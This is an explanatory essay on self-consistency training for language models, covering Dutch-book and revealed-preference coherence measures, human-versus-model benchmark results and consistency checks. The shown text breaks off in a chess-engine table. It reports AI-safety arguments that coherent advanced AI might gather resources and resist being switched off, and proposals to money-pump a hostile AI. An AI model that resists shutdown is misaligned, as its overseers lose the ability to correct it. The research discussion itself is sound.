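# Self-consistency training without outcome rewards, and whether it can make AI models more coherent than people

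## What it means for a model to be coherent

A set of answers, probabilities or choices is coherent when all of them can belong to one consistent set of beliefs or preferences. For example, a language model is incoherent if it gives a 60% chance of rain in Boston tomorrow in one conversation and a 60% chance of no rain in another. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, so at least one of them is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing whether it rains.

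Self-consistency training is a family of methods that improve a model by using whether its answers clash. The developer computes a training signal from the model's own outputs or activations (the numbers inside the network while it works), without an outcome reward, which is an outside signal about whether an answer was right or an action succeeded. These methods are attractive mostly because correct answers are expensive to collect, and for many questions about the future nobody has them yet, whereas a developer can check immediately whether two answers clash. It is still unclear how far these methods can go, and whether a model can become more coherent than the people whose writing it learned from.

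### Where the two figures come from

A pretrained model has learned only to predict the next piece of text (a word or part of a word) in a large, mostly human-written corpus. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next piece. A program picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The "60%" in a reply is therefore a string of characters that was likely to follow that question.

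The model's probabilities for the next piece of text add up to one because the last step of the computation forces them to, but they are probabilities of text rather than events. Nothing in the procedure ensures that the model's answer to "Will it rain?" is consistent with its answer to "Will it stay dry?", and neither does training on text written by millions of people who disagree. Fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on a smaller set of data to turn it into an assistant, changes which replies are likely but does not by itself ensure this consistency.

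Asking a model the same question ten times does not show whether its answers to related questions are consistent. It might answer "60%" every time when asked how likely an event is, and also "60%" every time when asked how likely the event is not to happen. Its answers to each question would be perfectly self-consistent, but the two probabilities would add up to 120% instead of 100%.

### Contradictions, bets and sure loss

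Coherence means something different for each kind of output. Assertions are logically coherent if they do not contradict each other. If a model says that Ann is taller than Bob, Bob is taller than Cem and Cem is taller than Ann, its three answers cannot all be true. Probabilistic coherence applies to degrees of confidence, and preferential coherence applies to choices, which must fit a single utility function (a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is). *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) takes theorems from decision theory that characterise exactly which probabilities and choices are coherent, and derives from each theorem a penalty that a developer can compute without knowing the correct answers.

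Betting can test whether a model's probabilities are coherent. If the model gives an event a 60% probability, then 0.60 is its fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and it must buy or sell at that price. A Dutch book is a set of bets at such prices that together lose the model money whatever happens. The model's probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book can be made against them. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that this is true if and only if some probability measure agrees with all of them.

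Andrews turns this into a number, the sure-loss measure L(p). Let the bettor place a stake bᵢ on each event Eᵢ, positive for buying tickets and negative for selling them. Then

L(p) is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee, whatever happens, by betting at the model's probabilities p with limited total stakes: L(p) = the maximum over stakes b of [ the minimum over states of Σ bᵢ (1 if Eᵢ happens, else 0, minus p(Eᵢ)) ], with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1. Here bᵢ is the stake on event Eᵢ, and it is negative when the bettor bets against the event.

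L(p) is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake. The stakes are limited because otherwise the bettor could scale up any Dutch book indefinitely. A standard linear program finds the best stakes, and L(p) is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

In the Boston case, the model overprices both tickets, so the bettor sells it half a unit of each. The model pays 0.30 for each half unit, or 0.60 in all. Tomorrow exactly one of the tickets pays out, which costs the bettor 0.50. The bettor keeps 0.10 whether or not it rains, and no other stakes guarantee more, so L(p) = 0.1. The loss reaches its maximum, 0.5, when a model gives 100% to both rain and no rain.

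By linear programming duality, L(p) also equals the smallest correction that would make the figures coherent, measured by the largest change to any single figure. The nearest coherent answer to 60/60 is 50/50, which moves each figure by 0.1. Since the correct probabilities are coherent, we can tell without an outcome that at least one of the model's figures is wrong by at least 0.1. But the penalty does not show which figure is wrong, and 50/50 is not necessarily correct. The answers 60/40, 40/60 and 99/1 are also coherent and also have a penalty of zero.

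Andrews's measure detects any incoherence in a set of probabilities, including kinds that simpler checks miss. Suppose a model gives each of three candidates a 40% chance of winning an election that one of them must win, and a 60% chance of losing it. Each candidate's two probabilities add up to 100%, so a check that only compares events with their negations finds nothing wrong. The linear program uses all six probabilities together, so it can find a bet that makes money no matter who wins. A bettor who sells a third of a ticket on each candidate collects 0.40, pays out 0.33 and keeps about 0.07.

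Calling a set of answers coherent or incoherent assumes that they come from one agent, which is less obvious for a language model than for a person. The same model will play a cautious forecaster or a reckless one on request, and it is unclear why the two forecasters' figures should agree. Andrews therefore recommends fixing a role for each batch of questions and testing for coherence within that role. If rewording a problem changes the model's answer, however, he counts that as a violation and would penalise it.

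### Choices that fit one utility function

Choices don't come with numbers, so a test of preferences has to infer them from what the agent picked and what else it could have picked. Economists call this revealed preference. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable has revealed a preference for the first over the second, and such comparisons can form chains. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires these comparisons to be consistent. If the purchases reveal basket A to be at least as good as basket B, directly or through a chain, then A must have cost at least the shopper's whole budget when they bought B. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, is the counterpart for choices of de Finetti's theorem for probabilities. It shows that choices satisfy GARP if and only if they all maximise a single well-behaved utility function.

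Suppose that a developer tells a model to spend $10 a day on tea and coffee, and changes the prices overnight.

| Day | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Basket chosen | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 tea, 4 coffee | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 tea, 2 coffee | $8 |

On both Monday and Tuesday, the model could have bought the other day's basket and had $2 left over, but it didn't. No utility function can rank each basket above the other, so these choices violate GARP.

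A pass-or-fail result is a crude training signal. The Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) measures how severe a failure is. For a factor e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as evidence that the shopper preferred it to another basket only if the other basket cost at most e times what the shopper spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. When e is 0.9, the threshold for a $10 purchase is $9, so both $8 baskets fall below it and the contradiction remains. When e is 0.8, the threshold is $8. Neither basket costs strictly less than that, as a contradiction requires, so the contradiction disappears. The CCEI is therefore 0.8, and Andrews's penalty, 1 − CCEI, is 0.2.

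The CCEI can miss a violation of GARP. If Monday's budget were $8 and the model bought 2 tea and 3 coffee, Tuesday's basket would cost exactly Monday's budget, and Monday's basket would cost $7 on Tuesday, when the model spent $10. These choices would still violate GARP, but the slightest discount would remove the first comparison, so the CCEI would be a perfect 1. Andrews proves that randomly drawn prices avoid such exact ties with probability one if the model spends its whole budget and each choice depends only on that day's prices and budget. He also notes that economists have deeper doubts about how to interpret the index. The alternatives measure how much money a trader could extract from the inconsistent choices. They detect every violation of GARP, but they can jump when a choice changes slightly, which makes them awkward to train on.

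His last penalty covers beliefs and preferences together, since a model could do well on each separately and still fail to combine them. Suppose a model has $10 per round to spend on tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. In the first round, both kinds cost $1, and the model buys 6 rain tickets and 4 dry ones. In the second, rain tickets cost $1 and dry tickets cost $2, and it buys 2 rain tickets and 4 dry ones. These purchases satisfy GARP, because the first round's basket would have cost $14 in the second. But if each extra dollar is worth no more to the model than the last, no single belief about the weather can explain both rounds, because the first makes sense only if rain is at least as likely as dry weather, and the second only if dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain.

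Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the exact condition for choices like these to fit one belief and one utility function. Andrews grades departures from it much as the CCEI does, by shrinking the larger payoff in each comparison until the contradiction disappears. Here that happens when 6 shrinks to 4, for a score of 0.67 and a penalty of 0.33. He knew of no one who had run this test on a language model. The test is also the most debatable of his standards, because it counts as a fault any preference for known risks over unknown ones and any sense that a dollar is worth more on a wet day. A sensible agent might have both, and they are much easier to excuse than a Dutch book.

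### Coherent, accurate, calibrated

A model can be coherent but wrong. For example, it could assign a 95% probability to Sydney being the capital of Australia and 5% to Sydney not being the capital, then answer every follow-up question consistently with those probabilities. Accuracy is agreement with the truth, and checking a model's answers against each other won't make it accurate if its mistakes are all consistent.

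Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a model gives a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of dry weather every day for a hundred days, and it rains on fifty of them, its probabilities are coherent each day but badly calibrated over the period. A model can also be calibrated but incoherent. Suppose it gives 60% to each of ten statements, and six turn out to be true. It is perfectly calibrated on those ten, but two of them could be "it will rain in Boston tomorrow" and "it will not", and the bettor in the earlier example would collect the same 0.10.

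Checking a model's coherence, unlike checking its calibration, does not require outcomes. This makes coherence appealing as a training signal but also limits it. An incoherent model must have an error somewhere, but a coherent one can still be wrong about the world. Whether making a model more coherent also tends to make it more accurate is an empirical question. Andrews proposes his penalties for measurement and as a supplement to other training signals, and warns that a model could satisfy every axiom with terrible beliefs and terrible goals.

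### Why coherence matters in debates about AI

Long before anyone proposed training AI models to be coherent, writers on AI risk hoped to use coherence to predict what very capable systems would be like. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, starts with a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. The diner pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, swaps that for onion, then swaps the onion for mushroom, and ends up with the original slice and a penny less. Philosophers call this a money pump. Yudkowsky claims more generally that an agent who avoids all such pointless losses must behave as if it were maximising expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Others went on to infer that advanced AI would pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched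 off.

Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem shows this. De Finetti's result constrains only beliefs, not preferences. The best-known theorem about expected utility, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derives expected-utility maximisation from four axioms, without reference to exploitation. One of those axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley's counterexample is someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, and still cannot when a dollar is added to the egg. Such an agent does not maximise expected utility, but it can avoid the money pumps that target its incomplete preferences by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The proof that this policy never goes against the agent's preferences assumes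 that the agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and real agents seldom do. Still, the point seems right, and it also applies to GARP, because an agent with gaps in its preferences could make the tea and coffee purchases above without acting against any preference it has.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection. Even if advanced AI does maximise expected utility, any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches on the floor is coherent if its utility function assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Coherence alone therefore cannot imply goals in the ordinary sense. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts this logic but disputes its relevance. She cares about which behaviour becomes more probable, and argues that coherence concerns an agent's internal preferences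 as well as its visible acts. In her example, an assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, then gives up the mornings for $1 off, so it pays $6 for the membership it had at $5. Some utility function fits that sequence, but if the assistant wants its owner to have both money and gym access, it has a reason to change. The change will probably make it pursue those ends more effectively.

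In the comments under Grace's essay, the two nearly agreed. Shah accepted that an agent with weak goals has some reason to develop strong ones, but he doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals. Neither claimed to know how strong the pressure is. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that nobody has yet explained what it means for a real system, as opposed to a mathematical one, to maximise expected utility.

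The pressure Grace describes also changes an agent only under certain conditions. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the agent must be able to detect its incoherence, face losses large enough to matter, respond to them by wanting to be coherent, and be able to alter its own preferences. A developer who trains a model on L(p) or 1 − CCEI doesn't need these conditions, because the developer detects the violations and adjusts the model, whether or not the model has any goals that incoherence would frustrate.

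## Whether imitating people limits a model's coherence

Training on penalties like Andrews's is worth the trouble only if ordinary training leaves a model incoherent. A short argument concludes that it must:

1. What people write is incoherent.
2. A model that predicts human writing well reproduces its contradictions.
3. So a pretrained model is at most as coherent as people.

Both premises contain a good deal of truth, but they don't show that imitating people limits a model's coherence. A pretrained model blends the answers of many writers, and the blend can be less coherent than any one of them or more coherent than all of them. A developer who wants a model to be more coherent than people therefore may not need to train it on something besides human text.

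### What the premises establish

People are incoherent. Many judge that a politically active woman is more likely to be "a bank teller and a feminist" than "a bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. People do better when they divide a budget between two goods, as in the tea and coffee example. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) collects human averages from comparable experiments, and they range from 0.860 to 0.980 on the CCEI, where 1 is perfect. The human level of coherence therefore depends on the test, and a model could be above it on one test and below it on another.

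Models also learn from what people write, which differs from the answers people would give on the spot. Someone who writes a probability textbook checks the solutions before publishing them, but may still get the Linda problem wrong by judging that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A training corpus is therefore more coherent than the people who wrote it in one respect, but less coherent in another, because it also contains their disagreements with each other.

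Pretraining doesn't directly reward a model for being more consistent than its sources, because it scores the model only on how well its probabilities match the text. Suppose writers usually give some event a 60% chance of happening, but give it a 50% chance of not happening when the question is put that way. The best predictor of their writing will produce both figures, which add up to 110%. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) go further. They argue that the internal states of a pretrained model succeed or fail by how well they capture the text, so a false picture of the world would work perfectly well if it was the simplest way to predict the text. On their view, such a model arguably has no beliefs, and norms of coherence apply to it no more than they apply to a toaster. One can accept the point about training without accepting this view.

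After a model predicts how likely each reply is, a program picks one using a setting called temperature, written τ. The program raises each reply's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, three possible answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% move to about 78%, 20% and 2%. Close to 0, the model almost always gives the most likely answer. The coherence of even a perfect predictor of human text therefore depends on the temperature. At 1 it gives each answer as often as people do, and near 0 it almost always gives the answer most common among them.

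### How coherent writers can make an incoherent model

Votes can produce contradictions that no voter holds. Goldstein uses this in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* to argue that anything that answers by predicting the next word must be open to exploitation. He shows that a model's replies can be incoherent even if we grant it semantic coherence, which requires its probabilities for pieces of text to respect what the text means. For instance, the probability of "yes" after "Is A true?" has to equal the probability of "no" after "Is A not true?".

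In his example A and B cannot both happen, and the model divides its weight among three hypotheses about how likely they are.

| | A | B | A or B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 30% | 40% | 70% | 0.4 |
| Second hypothesis | 10% | 20% | 30% | 0.3 |
| Third hypothesis | 20% | 10% | 30% | 0.3 |
| Likeliest answer | 30% | 40% | 30% | |
| Weighted average | 21% | 25% | 46% | |

Each hypothesis is coherent, since its figure for "A or B" is the sum of its figures for A and for B. If the model always picks the most likely answer, it gives A 30%, because that figure has a weight of 0.4 and the two alternatives have 0.3 each. It gives B 40% for the same reason. But the second and third hypotheses both give "A or B" 30%, and their combined weight is 0.6, so the model picks 30% even though its figures for A and B add up to 70%.

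A bettor can turn these answers into a Dutch book with tickets that pay $100. The model buys a ticket on A for $30 and a ticket on B for $40, and sells a ticket on "A or B" for $30, so it is down $40. If A or B happens, the model collects $100 on one ticket and pays out $100 on the one it sold. If neither happens, no ticket pays, so the model loses $40 in every case. Andrews's measure L(p) is about 0.13 for these answers, a little worse than for the forecast of 60% rain and 60% dry.

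Goldstein finds the same problem in choices. Suppose the model puts a weight of 0.4 on the ranking A > B > C, and 0.2 on each of B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. Then the rankings that place A above B have a total weight of 0.6, as do those that place B above C and those that place C above A. A model that picks the most likely answer to each question will pay a little to move from B to A, from C to B and from A to C, so it is open to a money pump. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with hypotheses in place of voters.

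The hypotheses in Goldstein's example could equally be authors. A pretrained model weights each view by how often it appears in the corpus, so the table could describe three perfectly coherent writers and a model that learned from all of them. On this reading, the example shows that a model can be less coherent than any of its sources. Sampling at a higher temperature makes this worse, because the model may answer one question as one writer would and the next as another would. Any two rankings that disagree are then enough to produce a cycle.

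The averages in the last row of the table suggest a partial remedy. A weighted average of coherent probabilities is coherent, which is why 21% and 25% add up to 46%. Goldstein says a person who was unsure which hypothesis was right would answer with these averages. A developer could obtain them by asking the model each question many times at temperature 1 and averaging the answers. So the contradiction comes as much from how the program picks a reply as from what the model has learned.

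Goldstein considers three objections to his argument. His examples put each question to the model in a fresh conversation, and he accepts that a model that could see its earlier answers of 30% and 40% might then answer 70%. In that case the coherent agent would be the conversation, and a new conversation could produce a different agent. The model might also hold coherent probabilities somewhere inside the network. Goldstein allows for this but denies that they would be beliefs, because the model picks words by how likely they are instead of weighing beliefs against desires. Its answers would also still be open to a Dutch book.

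Finally, the model could become nearly certain of one figure for each question instead of spreading its weight. Goldstein answers that training works against this, because human text about likelihoods is varied and a model that predicts it well has to be varied too. I think his argument goes too far if he means it to cover the assistants that people use. He calls fine-tuning irrelevant, but fine-tuning can reward an assistant for something other than matching the spread of human text. Hofweber and colleagues point out that human raters can reward truthfulness, for example. Such training could well produce a model that answers "46%" with near certainty. Goldstein's condition for the contradiction about A and B is that no hypothesis has more than half the weight. If one does, its answers win every vote, so the model is as coherent as that hypothesis.

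Goldstein also proposes using money pumps to strip a hostile AI of its resources. The plan would depend on the AI not seeing its earlier trades, so he suggests that short conversations may be safer.

### What averaging cancels and what it leaves

The vote that produces these contradictions can also remove mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when a model trained purely to imitate can outperform the best of the experts it imitates. They first prove that it can't do so by imitation alone. Suppose that k experts f₁ to fₖ are equally likely to have answered any given question. With unlimited data, the best imitator gives each answer as often as the experts do on average. If R is the average score, then

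R(imitator) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ the highest R(fᵢ).

The imitator's performance is an average of the experts' performance, so it cannot exceed that of the best expert. This imitation limit holds only at a temperature of 1, and only if every expert is equally likely to answer every question. If experts answer more of the questions they are good at, the imitator may outperform the best expert even at a temperature of 1.

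Lowering the temperature can let a model outperform the people it imitates, because the model then favors the answer they give most often, as a majority vote would. Suppose an expert knows the best move but plays at random some of the time. The best move is still the most likely one, so a model imitating the expert at a temperature near 0 always plays it and outperforms the expert. The same works for several experts who each know a different part of the subject and guess elsewhere, because their guesses are spread over many answers, while any expert who knows the answer gives the correct one.

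Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They made three training sets from about a billion human games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023, keeping only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. On each set they trained a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in a written list of moves. The training data didn't include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

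At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although elsewhere the paper puts the first model nearer 1450. At a temperature of 1, neither outplayed the players it was trained on. Most of the gain came from a few positions. Against the weakest Stockfish, lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised how often the model played Stockfish's preferred move, from 22.6% to 29.6%. This is consistent with weak players mostly playing sensible moves and occasionally making blunders that differ from player to player.

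The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data were too uniform. Moves in common positions varied most in the 1000 set, less in the 1300 set and least in the 1500 set. A player rated 1000 may play roughly like a 1500 player with added noise, but the same is not true of a 1500 player compared with one rated 2000. If that is right, most players at 1500 share the mistakes that remain, and a vote cannot remove them. This is still a hypothesis because there were only three training sets, but it agrees with a simulation in which the imitator beat its experts when they differed a lot and the temperature was low.

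The general rule is easy to write down. Suppose n people estimate a quantity, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has a variance of

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero while the first stays the same. If each person is typically off by 10 percentage points and ρ is 0, the average of 10,000 people is typically off by 0.1 points. If ρ is 0.3, even the average of an infinite crowd is typically off by about 5.5 points.

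The experiment doesn't directly test coherence, because chess ratings measure skill, but the same rule should apply. Suppose that each writer's estimates of the chance of rain and the chance of dry weather differ from the correct figures by independent random amounts. No writer's two estimates will add up to exactly 100%, but the averages over many writers will add up to very nearly 100%. Averaging doesn't remove the conjunction fallacy, because people tend to err in the same direction. If 80% of writers rank "bank teller and feminist" above "bank teller", a model that imitates them at a temperature near 0 will make the mistake every time. Voting would therefore leave a model less coherent than the average person on errors that most people share.

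A model can also surpass its sources in ways other than averaging. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call the chess effect skill denoising and add two others, skill selection and skill generalization. Using simulated experts who write down facts from a knowledge graph according to their own expertise, they found that several kinds of diversity in the data help a model surpass its sources. Whether surpassing them also makes the model's answers fit together better is a separate question. Zhang and colleagues present their chess result as the removal of errors, and say it is not evidence of solutions that a human expert could not have devised.

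### Models and people on the same tests

In theory, a model could be more or less coherent than people, so its coherence has to be measured. In the most direct comparison, a study of spending decisions called *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT, to divide 100 points between two goods at randomly drawn prices. Each run of 25 decisions gave one CCEI score, and they did 100 runs in each of four settings, for 10,000 decisions. Depending on the setting, the two goods were risky assets, payments today and in a month, payments to oneself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They also gave the same tasks, with instructions as similar as possible, to 347 people from a representative sample of Americans.

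The model scored higher than the people in all four settings. Its scores stayed high at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, so its lead probably doesn't depend on the temperature of 0 used in the main runs, which reduces randomness in a way people can't. The scores also stayed high when the prompt assigned the model a different age, sex, education or ethnic group.

Two changes to the questions lowered the model's score more. The main runs gave prices in the form "1 point = X units of commodity". When Chen and colleagues instead wrote "Y points = 1 unit of commodity", which doesn't change which baskets are affordable, the score fell significantly. It also fell when they replaced the free choice with a list of eleven baskets. An agent with one stable utility function should make the same choices however the experimenter writes the prices. The model seems to me more to be following a rule that suits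 one form of question than acting on settled preferences.

The test is also easy to pass with such a rule. A shopper who always spends half the budget on each good scores a perfect 1 at any prices, as does one who always spends everything on the cheaper good. Neither has to remember earlier choices or consider anything else. People could follow these rules too and often don't, so the model's lead is real, but the test covers only two goods.

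Later models kept the lead, more or less. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* reports these averages:

| | CCEI, choices about risk | CCEI, choices about sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| People, averages in earlier experiments | 0.881 to 0.980 | 0.860 to 0.967 |

GPT and DeepSeek are above every human average in the table. Llama is within the human range on risk and barely above it on sharing. Qwen ties with the best human group on risk. These are averages from different groups of people on comparable tasks, so small gaps mean little.

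In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models' probability judgments often violated identities of probability theory, in systematic ways that resembled human errors. When they asked a model for the same judgment repeatedly, its answers varied most for events of middling probability and less for events that seemed very likely or very unlikely, as people's answers do. We would expect these patterns if models inherit the errors that people share.

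Similar errors aren't proof that models copied them from people. According to a theory called the Bayesian Sampler, people judge a probability by drawing a few examples in their minds. Zhu and Griffiths propose a link to this theory, suggesting that models trained to predict text do something comparable. If so, the similar errors could come from a similar way of computing answers.

Newer models do much better, at least on one identity. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on the law of total probability, which ties the probability of an event X to the probabilities of the different situations z in which it might occur:

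P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z).

For example, a prompt might describe a news source's record of past reports and ask whether its latest claim is true. Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to the source being careful, and a probability to the claim being true of 90% if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. The overall probability that the claim is true should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%. Potash asked for each of these figures in a separate conversation, the setting where Goldstein expects contradictions, and measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in log-odds. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, and much less near 0% or 100%.

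He also asked some of the questions in three wordings, which let him separate gaps that depend on the wording from those that persist.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Persistent gap clearly above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | no |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | no |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | yes |
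| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | no |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | yes |

(Potash computes the persistent gap from a subset of the questions and by a formula that gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average gap, as it does for DeepSeek.)

The two leading models had average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly vary with the wording of the question, so a developer could remove much of the gap by averaging across wordings. Gemini's answers vary about as much, but around averages that are inconsistent with each other, so asking again doesn't help. A single model's errors can therefore be independent or shared across wordings, just as errors in human text can be independent or shared across writers.

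Every model was nearly perfect when the prompt supplied all the numbers for a synthetic problem and left only a calculation, with average gaps of at most 0.055. When the prompt used phrases such as "usually" and the claim at issue combined several smaller claims, the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. On these questions, Haiku and DeepSeek tended to give the whole claim a higher probability than their other answers implied, as someone who commits the conjunction fallacy would. Gemini tended to give it a lower one, so the human pattern that Zhu and Griffiths saw is not universal among current models.

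Potash compares models with one another and with exact calculations, not with people. His figures show that the best models are highly coherent on this test, but not whether they are more coherent than people, or by how much. The figures count against Goldstein's argument but don't refute it. As he would predict, the gaps rarely vanish entirely, but the typical gap is less than one percentage point, and a bettor would make very little from it.

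None of these results settles the imitation argument, because it is about pretrained models, while GPT-3.5-Turbo is a fine-tuned chat model and the models in Potash's test are assistants that reason before they answer. Their coherence could come from averaging over writers, from the extra training or from the calculations they write out before answering. The results do rule out the broader claim that a model that starts from human text must stay at or below the human level on every test.

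### Incoherence as a share of error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use the word "incoherence" for something else, and their results are easy to misread as evidence about contradictions. They ask a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's typical answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that typical answer. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has only bias, while one that is typically right but sometimes strays has only variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error. It therefore measures what this report calls self-consistency across repeated samples, but only as a share of the model's error. The forecaster that always gives 60% for rain and 60% for dry weather would get the best possible score,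 0, even though its probabilities add up to 120%.

The researchers wanted to know how advanced AI would fail. If a model's errors are mostly bias, it may be consistently pursuing a wrong goal, whereas errors that are mostly variance look more like industrial accidents. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 samples per question.

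The clearest finding is that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Hard questions call for more reasoning, so this could reflect difficulty. To check, Hägele and colleagues divided the samples for each question into a longer and a shorter half. Variance made up a substantially larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both. But giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced variance's share of the error for every model except Sonnet 4. Potash found no general link between the length of a model's reasoning and its coherence. His finding is compatible with theirs because he measured whether answers to different questions fit together.

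Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias did not change.

Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones made fewer errors overall. Variance accounted for a smaller share of their errors on easy questions and a larger share on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the trend on hard questions noisy. They concluded that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence, and that failures of advanced AI are likely to be inconsistent.

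*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay published soon after the paper, criticises both its definition of coherence and its conclusion. By that definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent, and a model that hardly ever fails is very incoherent if its variance is tiny but its bias is even smaller. The essay also argues that in most of the experiments, incoherence fell or stayed the same as models grew. It cites Google's Gemma 3 models, for which incoherence fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. It attributes the upward slopes for Qwen3 to noise.

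One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence". For this report's question, the criticism of the definition seems right to me, because the share can rise while a model becomes more consistent in absolute terms, if its bias falls faster. The essay accepts that the paper could honestly have reported a result about length.

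Most of these models also had training well beyond imitation, including reinforcement learning that taught them to reason at length. In one experiment, though, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to imitate a hand-written optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The optimiser's behaviour fits a single goal exactly, so these models were imitating a perfectly coherent source.

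The imitators still drifted when they had to continue from their own earlier steps. As they got larger, they came closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The essay objects that the smaller models' bias shows a lack of ability rather than a wrong aim, which is a fair reason not to draw lessons about misaligned AI from the experiment. Even so, training on a perfectly consistent source did not make the imitators equally consistent, because small prediction errors built up over many steps.

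## Testing models for contradictions when no one knows the right answer

A developer can test almost any kind of output for contradictions, not only probabilities and shopping baskets. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) sets out a general method, intended for systems that outperform every human at some task, so that nobody can judge whether their individual decisions are right.

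Let f be the model, and let x₁, x₂, … be inputs whose correct answers nobody knows. A consistency check pairs a condition P on the inputs with a condition Q on the answers, such that the correct answers must satisfy Q whenever the inputs satisfy P. The model is consistent with respect to the check if

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

for all inputs. For example, P might require that x₁ asks whether a football team will win a tournament and x₂ asks whether the same team will survive the group stage. Q then requires the first probability to be no higher than the second. If a model answers 50% and 40%, at least one of its answers is wrong, though the check can't tell us which.

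A model can pass any number of checks and still be wrong, but a single violation proves that it has made a mistake, as long as P actually holds. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 reword forecasting questions and then filtered the results by hand. One example in their paper changes "at least 100 deaths" to "no less than 100 casualties". Casualties can include the wounded, so a careful forecaster might reasonably give the two versions different probabilities. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that some faulty checks of this kind may remain.

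### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

Chess suits this method because chess engines are far stronger than people, but even a beginner knows that some positions are equivalent. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that searches possible continuations and rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). They ran four checks, each measuring the gap between ratings that should have matched.

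| Change to the position | Why the rating should match | Positions | Gap above 0.05 | Gap above 0.25 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | Direction doesn't matter without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
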